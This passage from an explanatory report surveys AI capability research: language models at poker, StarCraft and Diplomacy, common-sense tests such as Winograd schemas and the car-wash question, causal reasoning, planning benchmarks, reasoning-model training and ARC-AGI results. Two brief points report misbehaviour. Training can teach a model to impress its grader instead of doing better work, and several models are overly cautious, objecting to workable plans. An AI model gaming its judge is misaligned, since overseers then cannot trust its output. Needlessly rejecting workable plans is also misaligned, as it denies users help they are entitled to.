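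Li and colleagues gave the model advice from a library written by expert players. Ordinary code described the situation, including the type of hand and the betting so far, then selected the relevant advice and ruled out poor actions. This cut losses by 49% to 61%, though it isn't clear how much of that came from better strategy and how much from preventing misread cards. The method runs no equilibrium solver during play, but the experts had learned from solvers, so their advice drew partly on solver results.

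*Poker Arena* (2026) had seven leading models play 50 tournaments and rated them on nine skills. Four models each came first on at least one skill. Giving the models a lasting memory helped GPT, hurt Kimi and made no difference to Claude. The tournaments totaled only 1,000 hands, very few for a game with so much luck.

### StarCraft by language model

Unlike poker, StarCraft continues while a model computes its next action. *JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by dividing the work. GPT-6 Astra set goals and spending priorities about once a minute, and JEV, a small, fast model, picked an action from a list in under half a second. Ordinary code determined where buildings went and carried out the details.

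The pair won all four games against built-in opponents that don't cheat, including two against the strongest of these. It lost to the next level up, which can see more of the map. This is well short of AlphaStar's Grandmaster level, but a game cost only $3.71 in model fees, and neither model had been trained specifically to play StarCraft.

When JEV played alone for 20 minutes against a very weak opponent, it never built a second base because it kept spending its money on cheaper things it could already afford. GPT-6's plan prevented this by setting money aside. Ma and colleagues therefore solved the problem of long horizons by building a hierarchy by hand, with slow planning above and quick actions below, which is the sort of structure OpenAI Five turned out not to need.

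The comparison isn't a clean test of planning, since the list of actions and other parts of the system also improved in between. Planning did little for small battles. Across 105 of them, the pair won only seven, up from three for JEV alone, though it destroyed 38% of enemy units on average, up from 16.5%.

A language model can also write a program that plays the game. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave each model one hour to write a bot for StarCraft: Brood War, the predecessor of StarCraft II. GPT-6 Astra wrote the best bots, but they won only 7% of their games against the three strongest bots written by people. An hour is a short time to write a StarCraft bot. The models that did well mostly spent it on practice games against strong opponents, even while they were still losing.

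### Diplomacy

*Democratizing Diplomacy* tested general-purpose models on the full game, including negotiation, without the special training that Cicero had. Each model played France 20 times against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models scored higher on average, and o3 and Kimi K2 scored highest. However, between 6% and 14% of the models' orders contained errors. The opponents were weak and none were human, so these results can't show how close the models are to human players.

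Negotiation may have narrowed the gap between o3 and Kimi K2. When the models couldn't send messages, o3 scored clearly higher, but when they could, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Kimi K2 may have negotiated well enough to make up for weaker tactics, or o3's promises may have hurt its score.

Training a model for a specific game still helps. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a language model fine-tuned for Diplomacy without messages between players. With search switched off for all players, it won 22% of its games against a pool of programs that included Cicero. It played each game against six copies of one program, so a player of equal strength would have won about 14%.

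### Games with less practice behind them

Poker and StarCraft have enormous literatures, which the models have read. Newer games give some idea of how well their skill carries over.

Slay the Spire is a single-player card game in which the player builds a deck while fighting up a tower. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the best models win over 90% of runs at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Six months earlier, the best models struggled to win at all, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). In Balatro, which is loosely based on poker hands, a bot that combined GPT-6 Astra with Python tools for arithmetic repeatedly beat the hardest difficulty, Tom's Hardware reported.

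These games are popular, so the models' training data probably includes advice about them too. Earthborne Rangers, a much less famous board game, is a better test, though less strict than the ARC-AGI-3 games, whose rules players have to discover. It combines deck-building with turn-by-turn tactics, and an experienced person needs two to four hours for the part that Epoch AI uses. Early models scored far below an expert and hardly improved with repetition. Since GPT-6 Astra came out, the best models have averaged above the median human and occasionally matched the top players.

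The most recent language models also learn from playing. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* found that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Ten playthroughs would take an experienced person 20 to 40 hours, while OpenAI Five practiced for 45,000 years. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because the language models start with a great deal of knowledge from reading, but OpenAI Five had no way to use that knowledge.

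## Have language models acquired common sense?

Common sense covers what nearly everyone knows about objects, places and people, such as that water runs through a sieve or that nobody can be in two cities at once. People seldom write these things down because their readers already know them, so it seemed that language models, which learn from text, would never come across them.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a version of this argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Yann LeCun*, 2022). He thought babies learn how the world works mostly by watching it, and that this background knowledge may be the basis of common sense. A learner driver knows without trying it that steering off a cliff would end badly, but a reinforcement learning system with no model of the world would have to drive off thousands of times to learn this.

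LeCun gave an example of what text leaves out. Everyone knows that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object will move too. He believed that no text explains this, so a model trained only on text would never learn it, however powerful it became. This is a strict roadblock claim, and few sceptics made one so clearly. It applied only to text, because LeCun thought that learning by prediction, including from video, was "our best shot" at intelligence.

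Yann LeCun estimated on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* (2024) that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, 50 times as much data as in text that would take a person 170,000 years to read. The comparison is weaker than it looks because what we see is mostly the same from one moment to the next, and because blind children acquire common sense without visual data.

### The trophy and the suitcase

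In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense made of paired sentences. The best-known pair is:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

"It" means the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Readers understand this easily because they know how things fit into containers. Levesque called such a pair a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, who published a similar pair in 1972.

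Levesque wanted a test that programs couldn't pass with simple statistics about words. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains how the pairs help. The two sentences in a pair differ by one word, which changes the noun the pronoun refers to, and the test uses one of the two, picked at random. A rule that ignores the changed word, such as "choose the noun nearest the pronoun", gives the same answer for both sentences, so it is right half the time, which is no better than guessing.

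A program could still pick the right noun by its association with the changed word. The rules therefore excluded sentences such as "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

Pairs that met all the rules were hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour, and the standard collection has only 273 sentences. People get about 95% right.

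### From guessing to 90%

The challenge ran as a contest only once, in 2016. The organisers began with 60 pronoun problems from sources such as books and newspapers, because these were easier to collect than matched pairs. In a typical problem, from *Little Women*, Mrs. March gives a mother some tea while "she" dresses the baby as tenderly as if it were her own. The phrase "as if" implies that "she" isn't the baby's mother, so "she" must be Mrs. March.

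Six systems entered, and the best scored 58%. Most of the others relied on knowledge their developers had added for the published examples, and did no better than chance on new ones.

Language models closed most of the gap in 2019. A year earlier, systems built on BERT, an early language model, had done no better on a related test than a program that always gives the most common answer. In May 2019 Kocijan's team reached 72.5% on the 273 sentences, and in November another team reached 90.1%. The 2016 contest used different problems, so its scores aren't directly comparable, but the different problems can't explain such a large improvement.

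Both teams took a language model already trained on a large amount of text and trained it further on pronoun problems. The second team had paid online workers to write 44,000 similar problems, a collection called WinoGrande.

### How predicting words picks out the trophy

A language model can also answer a Winograd schema without any special practice. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, describe a common method. The tester replaces the pronoun with each option in turn and adds up how probable the model finds the words that come after it:

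score(option) = Σ log P(next word | the option and all earlier words)

The model's answer is the option with the higher score. Suppose the model gives "large" a probability of 10% after "because the trophy is too" and 2% after "because the suitcase is too", so it picks the trophy. If the probabilities are reversed for "small", it picks the suitcase in the second sentence.

A model can learn such probabilities even if nobody ever writes down how containers work. People write about sofas that wouldn't go through the door and about finding a bigger box for a present. They rely on what they know about size without stating it, and a network that has learned the pattern will predict these passages better. The old argument was right that common sense is seldom written down, but it doesn't follow that text can't teach it.

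A network might instead learn thousands of loose associations that happen to give the right answer. The 2019 scores alone couldn't rule this out.

### Why the designers were not convinced

Kocijan and colleagues, who include two creators of the Winograd Schema Challenge, concluded that solving the schemas is "not a surrogate for the ability to do commonsense reasoning". In hindsight, they agreed with critics who had warned of this early on. They noted that models with the right answer often couldn't give, or even recognise, the right explanation for it.

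Hofstadter, one of these critics, wrote to Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would lead engineers to find "clever tricks" for one narrow type of sentence without making progress on understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, thought a smart graduate student could solve it. Vid Kocijan, a graduate student at the time, built the first system to do much better than chance.

Hofstadter was right that a program could pass without understanding language as people do, but less right about how it would do so. Practice on pronoun problems helped, but the main change was pretraining on ordinary text, which also improves performance on many other language tasks.

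Some of the sentences were also easier than the designers had intended. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People often talk about repairing roofs and rarely about repairing trees, so a simple word association gives the answer. A later review found 37 such sentences among the 273. A program that got all of those right and guessed the rest would average about 57%, so these easy cases don't explain a score of 90%. Subtler associations might explain it, and the models' scores dropped significantly when other researchers tightened the data and the scoring.

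In 2025 Gevers and colleagues tested whether models did as well on WinoGrande when its sentences were reworded. They moved the missing word to the end of each sentence, and every model did worse. Llama 2 70B, the best model before the rewording, fell from 78% to 70%. On a sample of 100 sentences from the original Winograd collection, its score fell from 88% to 66%.

Memorisation probably explains part of the larger drop, since RedPajama, an open training collection, contains 58% of the original Winograd sentences. But scores also fell on the WinoGrande problems in the main test, and RedPajama contains only 1.7% of those.

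The rewriting also changed the scoring. The usual method compares how probable the same words are after each option, whereas the new one compares the probabilities of the options themselves, so a model might choose "suitcase" over "trophy" because it is a more common word. Gevers and colleagues think the new method measures the ability better, but the drop may still overstate how fragile the models' knowledge was.

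The models tested were also old by 2025, and the larger ones did better. On the rewritten sentences, the three Llama 2 models scored 58%, 62% and 70%, from smallest to largest, so the low scores don't seem to be a fixed limit.

### Marcus and Davis's lists of failures

Marcus and Davis tried a more open test, in which a model continues a short story. In January 2020 Marcus had published a set of easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong. According to *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* (2025), GPT-3 could later solve most of them.

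*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) reports 157 tests of GPT-3. In one, you add a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell it because you have a cold, and drink it because you are very thirsty. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis had designed the tests to be hard and had dropped those that AI Dungeon, a game based on GPT-3, handled well. GPT-3's score of 45% therefore reflects its performance on difficult cases and doesn't measure how often it lacked common sense.

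In *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that larger models would soon stop making this kind of mistake. He gave an improved GPT-3 six of the prompts the 2020 version had failed. It got four right and one wrong, and its answer to the sixth was questionable.

Davis and Marcus (2022) objected in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* that retesting only a model's failures can reveal improvements but never setbacks. They tested the improved version of GPT-3 on 80 of their examples, and it succeeded on 50%. The earlier version had succeeded on 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

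Some answers had even got worse. Asked how many frogs are on a log if six start there, two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022. But its mistakes were subtler and much less bizarre. For example, its 2022 answer was that the grape juice wouldn't taste great but would probably be fine, which Davis and Marcus marked as flawed because grape juice hardly spoils the taste.

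*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) reports that GPT-4 correctly answered all 15 problems from Marcus that Alexander had collected as GPT-3's failures. At the 2022 version's success rate of one half, the chance of getting all 15 right would have been about 1 in 33,000.

The problems were already on the web, so GPT-4 might have seen them in training. However, one commenter pointed out that the blog posts discussing them mostly showed GPT-3's wrong answers. Another commenter reworded a couple of the problems and found that GPT-4 did just as well. This is a weak test, but GPT-4's success probably reflects a real improvement.

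Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would need only a day with GPT-4 to find many new failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander turned down the bet because he expected them to succeed. Both men could be right, since each new model fixed most of the published failures and critics could still find others. But a list of failures is good evidence of a roadblock only if later models keep failing on problems of the same type.

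### What happened to the table

GPT-4 could easily answer LeCun's table question about a year after he described it. But GPT-4 had also trained on images, so this success alone doesn't prove that training on text was enough.

GPT-3, trained only on text, could already handle similar facts in 2022. Davis and Marcus told it that a sack of potatoes was on top of a bag of flour, and it answered that you would have to lift the potatoes off to get the flour. It also answered that a dining table wider than a doorway has to go through on its side. These are facts about how objects support and block one another, the kind of knowledge LeCun thought text couldn't supply.

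He may still be right that video or physical experience teaches such things faster, or that a robot needs more than sentences to act on them. But his prediction failed as a strict claim about what a model can learn from text. Most of the later evidence is about how reliably models use the common sense they have.

### The car-wash question

In early 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon asked four AI systems whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get a car washed. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

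In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered "drive" every time, and 33 never did. Most wrong answers pointed out that 50 metres is a short walk. For some right answers, the reasoning made no sense. In a first round, the model Sonar chose driving because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution.

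Wunderlich's company, Opper, sells access to AI models, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but it published the data from every run. It also had 10,000 people answer the same question, and only 71.5% chose driving. They probably answered in a hurry. Even so, the result undermines the common remark that anyone would get this right at once, so a single failure on a question like this doesn't show that a model lacks common sense.

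The question also became less useful as it became famous. Claude Opus 4.8 chose driving in the single vote recorded by Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*. In another of Opper's polls, Sonar Pro cited the "AI car wash test" to support its correct answer. Newer models may have read the solution, so researchers needed many new questions of the same type.

### Two larger collections of traps

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 short questions in 20 categories. One question is whether to google the troubleshooting steps or phone the provider when your internet connection is down. GPT-4o, from 2024, got 39.7% right. Claude Opus 4.6 got 80.3% right when allowed to reason at length before answering.

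Questions with a hidden physical requirement, like the car-wash question, were among the hardest, and eight models averaged 40% on them. That figure is rough because there were only five such questions. Tang also had no formal human baseline, and the car-wash poll suggests that people wouldn't score 100%.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger collection called SaliTrap. Each of its 1,145 items describes a plan that can't work and includes numbers that invite a calculation. Examples include carrying water in a slotted spoon, lighting a lighter 50 metres under water, and buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. To pass, a model has to point out the problem and refuse to work out the plan.

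Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, avoided the trap in 54.8% of items, and eight models scored below 30%. The models did worse on items that contained more numbers.

Wu and colleagues tested each candidate item on a strong model and kept those it failed. If the model spotted the trap, they had another model rewrite the item to hide the trap better. Models would score low on a collection built this way even if they rarely made such mistakes in ordinary use, so these scores don't estimate how common the mistakes are there.

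The table compares the two tests, with models answering BrainBench without extended reasoning.

| Model | BrainBench | SaliTrap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 41.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 45.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 54.8% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored about 30 points lower on SaliTrap, and much of that drop is probably due to how its items were selected. Newer models did better on both tests. Claude Opus 4.7, released two months after Claude Opus 4.6, scored 10 points higher. All these models predate GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2, so the best models of December 2026 may well do better still.

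### Knowledge that models hold but don't use

A model that recommends walking to a car wash has usually learned that the car has to be there. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether to walk or drive to a car wash, and it recommended walking in all 20 trials. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed, the model corrected itself in 19 of them. The follow-up question is a strong hint, but it doesn't state that the car has to be there.

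Jo then tried two ways of helping the model. When told that the car was parked in the driveway, along with other details about the user, the model answered correctly in 6 of 20 attempts. When made to describe the situation and the task before recommending anything, it answered correctly in 17 of 20. It had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct attempts, and as getting the person there in the three failures.

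The order matters because each token a model writes depends on the text before it. Once the model has written that the car must get to the car wash, it is likely to write "drive" next. If it has already written "walk", it tends to justify walking in the rest of its answer.

Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), supports this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 attempts with the same short instructions. When Jo put them inside the long instructions of a commercial product, which also told the model to lead with specifics, it answered correctly in 0% or 30% of attempts, depending on the user profile. In one case it answered "Walk" and then correctly explained why the car had to be there.

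Wu and colleagues found something similar on SaliTrap. GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but went along with the request in 44% of the items. When the researchers took such cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact by itself, each model gave a sound answer more than 90% of the time. But the models had already noticed the problem in all these cases, so the result is weak evidence about items in which a model never mentioned it.

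Wu and colleagues also told two models to first check whether a plan was possible, and both scored much higher. But every SaliTrap item contains a trap, so a model could get full marks by objecting to everything. Similarly, driving was always the right answer in Jo's experiments, so a model could get full marks by always choosing to drive.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, closed this gap by pairing each of 100 scenarios with a version in which the hidden requirement no longer applied. For example, if you were going to the car wash only to buy a gift card, you could walk. Seven of 14 models were too cautious. Llama-4 got 79% of the original scenarios right but only 51% of the altered ones, so some of its correct answers probably came from defaulting to the cautious option. Two models tended to overlook requirements that did apply, and the other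 five were fairly balanced.

They also tested ten models with four prompts, including one that asked the model to reason step by step and one that asked it to list the preconditions first. On average, the prompts raised accuracy on the original scenarios by only 1 to 4 points and lowered it on the altered ones by roughly 40 to 45. Such prompts may therefore seem to help largely because they make models more cautious, rather than better at telling which requirements apply.

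Finally, Li and colleagues applied a simple classifier to the internal activity of two small open models. It predicted whether the hidden requirement applied with 94.5% accuracy for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B. However, the two versions of a scenario are worded differently, and the classifier may have relied on that difference.

A second experiment tested whether this activity affected the answer. Li and colleagues ran a version of the scenario that stated the requirement outright, copied the model's activity at one layer, and inserted it while the model was answering the original version. In Qwen3-14B, this multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 600 and had little effect on the altered scenarios. In GPT-OSS-20B, it did almost nothing, although the classifier had found the same kind of information there. They conclude that GPT-OSS-20B represents the requirement but doesn't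 use it when choosing an answer. It is also possible that the information has to be in a different layer, or in several at once, to affect the answer.

A model that advises someone to walk to the car wash gives the same bad advice whether it lacks the fact that the car has to be there or fails to use it, but the remedies differ. If the model already has the fact, more text about cars would help little. Training would have to reward it for checking whether a plan can work, and include plenty of workable plans so that it doesn't simply learn to reject everything.

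## Can AI reason about causes, plan and solve unfamiliar problems?

Critics of deep learning argued that neural networks could not learn what causes what, make plans, solve puzzles unlike those in their training data, or come up with anything new. These claims were much broader than saying that a network would sometimes fail to think one step ahead, as someone does who walks to a car wash without the car.

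### Why watching doesn't reveal causes

The claim about causes has the strongest argument behind it, because part of it is a theorem. Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie (2018), in *The Book of Why*, sort questions about causes into three levels:

- **Association**, or P(y | x), is how likely y is in cases where x happens to be true.
- **Intervention**, or P(y | do(x)), is how likely y would be if someone made x true.
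- **Counterfactual**, or P(yₓ | x′, y′), is how likely y would have been if x had been true, given that x′ and y′ are what actually happened.

Suppose a lamp and a buzzer are always on together or off together, each half the time. Either the lamp's circuit switches on the buzzer, or the buzzer's circuit switches on the lamp. However long you record them, P(buzzer on | lamp on) = 1 in both cases, so you can't use the recording to predict what will happen if you turn on the lamp yourself. The buzzer would sound every time in the first case but only half the time in the second.

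Experiments settle that question, but they can leave counterfactual questions unanswered. Suppose that in a large trial, half the patients who take a drug recover, and so do half of those who don't take it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have died and kill everyone who would otherwise have recovered. The trial results are the same either way. If a patient took the drug and died, the chance that they would have lived without it is 0% in the first case and 100% in the second.

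Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2022) that these examples are typical. For almost every possible causal system, data from one level is not enough to answer some questions at higher levels. Extra assumptions, such as that two things have no hidden common cause, can make those questions answerable, but these assumptions can't come from the data alone.

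Pearl told Quanta Magazine in 2018 that deep learning's achievements amounted to "just curve fitting". If a network only fits associations, that would be a strict roadblock, because a larger network with more data of the same kind would fit them more precisely but still couldn't predict what turning on the lamp would do.

### How a language model can get around the theorem

The theorem applies to passive data on the lamp and the buzzer, but text also includes people's accounts of what they did and what happened next. A repair manual might mention that the buzzer kept sounding after someone unplugged the lamp. A model learns from this sentence passively, but it describes an intervention that rules out one of the two circuits. Medical journals contain the results of thousands of trials. People also learn most of what they know about causes from such accounts, and few of us have tested for ourselves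 whether smoking causes cancer.

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) objects that a model may repeat causal facts it has read without being able to work out new ones. Questions about made-up systems can test this. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2023) wrote 10,000 such yes-or-no questions, called *CLadder*, which cover all three of Pearl's levels and supply the necessary numbers. GPT-4 got about 62% right, and about 70% when a prompt led it through a formal causal analysis. Guessing would get about 50%, so GPT-4 had some of the skill but not much.

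A model can also do its own experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained a system only to imitate an expert who ran experiments. Given a new system to investigate, it ran its own experiments and correctly worked out causal links that it had never met in training. So passive training can teach a model how to gather experimental data. Reinforcement learning provides such data during training, because the system sees the results of its own actions. AlphaStar was trained partly this way, so if it lacked causal reasoning, as some critics said, Pearl's theorem doesn't explain why.

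Pearl was right about what passive data can establish, and scaling won't change that. But his argument doesn't apply to a system that reads about interventions or carries them out. The best recent evidence that models can use their own experiments comes from puzzle games without instructions, discussed below with the other unfamiliar puzzles.

### Planning with blocks

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argued that language models could not plan by themselves. He thought they recalled plans similar to ones in their training data, and were useful mainly for suggesting ideas that a separate program could check.

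His group's test, *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2022), relies heavily on Blocksworld, a standard toy problem in which a robot hand moves one block at a time. If block A is on block B and the goal is to have B on A, the plan is to lift A off B, put A down, pick up B, and stack B on A. A program checks whether each step is allowed and whether the last one reaches the goal, so any valid plan counts.

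The disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the rules but changes the words. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "stack" becomes "overcome", and one block may "crave" another. Another version uses random strings of letters. These changes don't affect a conventional planning program, which never uses the meanings of the words, but they should matter a lot to a system that relies on having read about stacking blocks.

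In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported that the best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the standard problems. None of the ordinary models they tested solved even 5% of the disguised ones. This is strong evidence that those models relied on familiar wording. (In an earlier study by the same group, 78% of 50 people found a valid plan for a standard problem. They didn't have to attempt the disguised version, which most people would also find harder.)

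The group then tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It solved 97.8% of the standard problems, 52.8% of those with misleading words and 37.3% of those with random strings. It solved only 23.6% of problems that needed 20 to 40 steps, and recognised only 27% of the impossible problems as impossible.

By late 2025 the gap was smaller. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp compared GPT-5 with LAMA, a strong conventional planner, on problems from a planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA. Disguising the names in the problems still hurt every language model tested, but less than it had hurt earlier ones.

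Kambhampati's claim was therefore true of the models of 2022 and 2023, since a drop from 62.6% to under 5% is hard to explain any other way. It stopped being true when models were trained differently.

### How reasoning models are trained

A reasoning model practises on questions whose answers a program can check, such as sums, or code that has to pass a set of tests. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a simple version of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025):

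1. The model writes several attempts at the same question, each with its working and a final answer.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. Training makes every token in the better-than-average attempts more likely, and every token in the worse ones less likely.
4. The process repeats with other questions.

The size of each adjustment depends on the attempt's advantage:

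Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Each correct attempt has a larger effect on the model because correct attempts were rarer. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so this kind of practice helps only with problems the model can already solve at least occasionally.

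The model can learn to reason without being shown how. Attempts that break a problem into parts or correct a mistake reach the right answer more often, so training makes these habits more common. DeepSeek applied the method directly to a pretrained model. During training, the model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and its score on AIME 2024, a math competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

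The method needs a reliable checker because it rewards whatever gets a good mark. An arithmetic checker gives good marks only to correct answers. A business strategy has to be marked by a person or another model, and training can teach the model to impress that judge instead of writing a better strategy. Waiting to see whether the business succeeds would be more reliable, but marking one attempt would take years.

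*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, argues that reasoning models can automate a field if the pretrained model knows enough about it and the field gives exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. The report says human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge of the field in this way. That seems overstated, since a good lawyer can't reason well about an unfamiliar branch of chemistry either, but the point about feedback fits how reasoning models are trained.

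### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and four colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that even reasoning models would reach a limit. They tested the models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could increase gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

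Ordinary language models matched or beat reasoning models on easy puzzles, but reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones. Both kinds failed almost every time once the puzzles passed a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote less, though they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't prevent the failure.

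Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which lists the AI model Claude Opus as a co-author. One objection was that the models got zero on some puzzles that are impossible to solve. In the river-crossing puzzle, a boat that holds three people can't get six or more pairs across under the rules. Lawsen later said he had meant the reply as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but this objection is correct.

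Lawsen also objected that the solutions to larger puzzles were too long for the models to write out. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list every one. Fifteen disks need 32,767 moves, or over 300,000 tokens at roughly ten tokens a move, but the limit was 64,000. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, the models wrote correct programs.

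Neither objection explains all the failures. A ten-disk puzzle takes only 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, and the models were already failing at around that size. One model also made a mistake within about five moves on a river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

A more likely explanation for the sudden collapse in Tower of Hanoi scores is that a small, steady error rate compounds over many moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete 1,023 moves without a mistake about 36% of the time. At 99% per move, it will do so only about 0.003% of the time.

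If language models collapse on long puzzles because errors accumulate, catching errors along the way should prevent the collapse. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues asked a small language model for one move at a time and had several copies vote on each move. This solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, with all 1,048,575 required moves correct. The researchers told the model which strategy to use, so the result shows that it could carry out a very long plan, but not that it could find one. It also shows that the collapse wasn't a fixed limit on what language models can do, even small ones.

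### Intelligence as learning efficiently

A system can do well on puzzles with blocks and disks by practising them. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought most tests of AI had this flaw. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough practice or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew, how much experience it needed, and how different the new tasks are from the old. By this measure OpenAI Five was not very intelligent, despite its great skill, because it needed 45,000 years of practice for one game.

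Chollet designed a test to go with the definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks assume only basic ideas that young children have, such as objects and simple geometry.

Here is an invented task of this type. In the first pair of grids, the input has a red bar of four cells, a green bar of three and a blue bar of two, and the output has only a blue bar of four cells. In the second pair, the input has a yellow bar of five cells, a blue bar of two and a single red cell, and the output has only a red bar of five cells. A rule that fits both pairs is that the longest bar stays and takes the colour of the shortest. The second pair is needed because the first also fits a rule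 in which red bars turn blue and the others vanish. The test grid has a green bar of six cells, a yellow bar of three and a blue bar of two, so the answer is a blue bar of six cells.

Most people find this easy, even though they have never seen the rule before. Every task has its own rule, so memorising millions of other grids does not directly help a network.

### From 0% to 97.5%

Pretraining alone made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Early contest winners didn't use language models. The best entry in 2020 tried huge numbers of short programs built from hand-written operations and got about 20%. In 2024, entries reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts the network on each task's examples before it answers.

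A preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC in December 2024. Using 172 times as much computing roughly halved its errors, raising the score to 87.5%. OpenAI had included the public ARC tasks in o3's training data.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses rules that combine several steps. People take about five minutes per task, compared with about 30 seconds in the first version. The table gives the main results on both versions. The results come from different hidden sets of tasks, so small differences mean little.

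| System | Year | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% | – |
| Contest winner, program search | 2020 | about 20% | – |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% | – |
| Contest entry, test-time training | 2024 | 53.5% | – |
| o3 preview | 2024 | 75.7% | – |
| Contest winner, NVARC | 2025 | – | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | – | 52.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% |
| Contest winner, Yi-Chia Chen | 2026 | – | 91.25% |
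| Average person | – | 64% | 66% |

The human average for ARC-AGI-1 is from *H-ARC* (2024), which used the harder of the two public sets. Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, gave the ARC-AGI-2 figure in Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel*. That figure may be too high, since *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a LessWrong post, puts typical human performance at around 50%. The post also suggests that some tasks have more than one reasonable answer. Either way, the best systems now do much better than the average person.

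They also became cheap. NVARC's network had only 4 billion parameters, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts its cost at $0.20 per task. GPT-5.2 cost $1.90 per task. The foundation had paid its human testers $5 per task, plus at least $115 for showing up.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% without internet access. Three other teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard using an open model and four modest graphics chips. Several agents wrote and tested small programs for each task, and another step revised their answers. Frieder credits the result to many such choices, none of them decisive.

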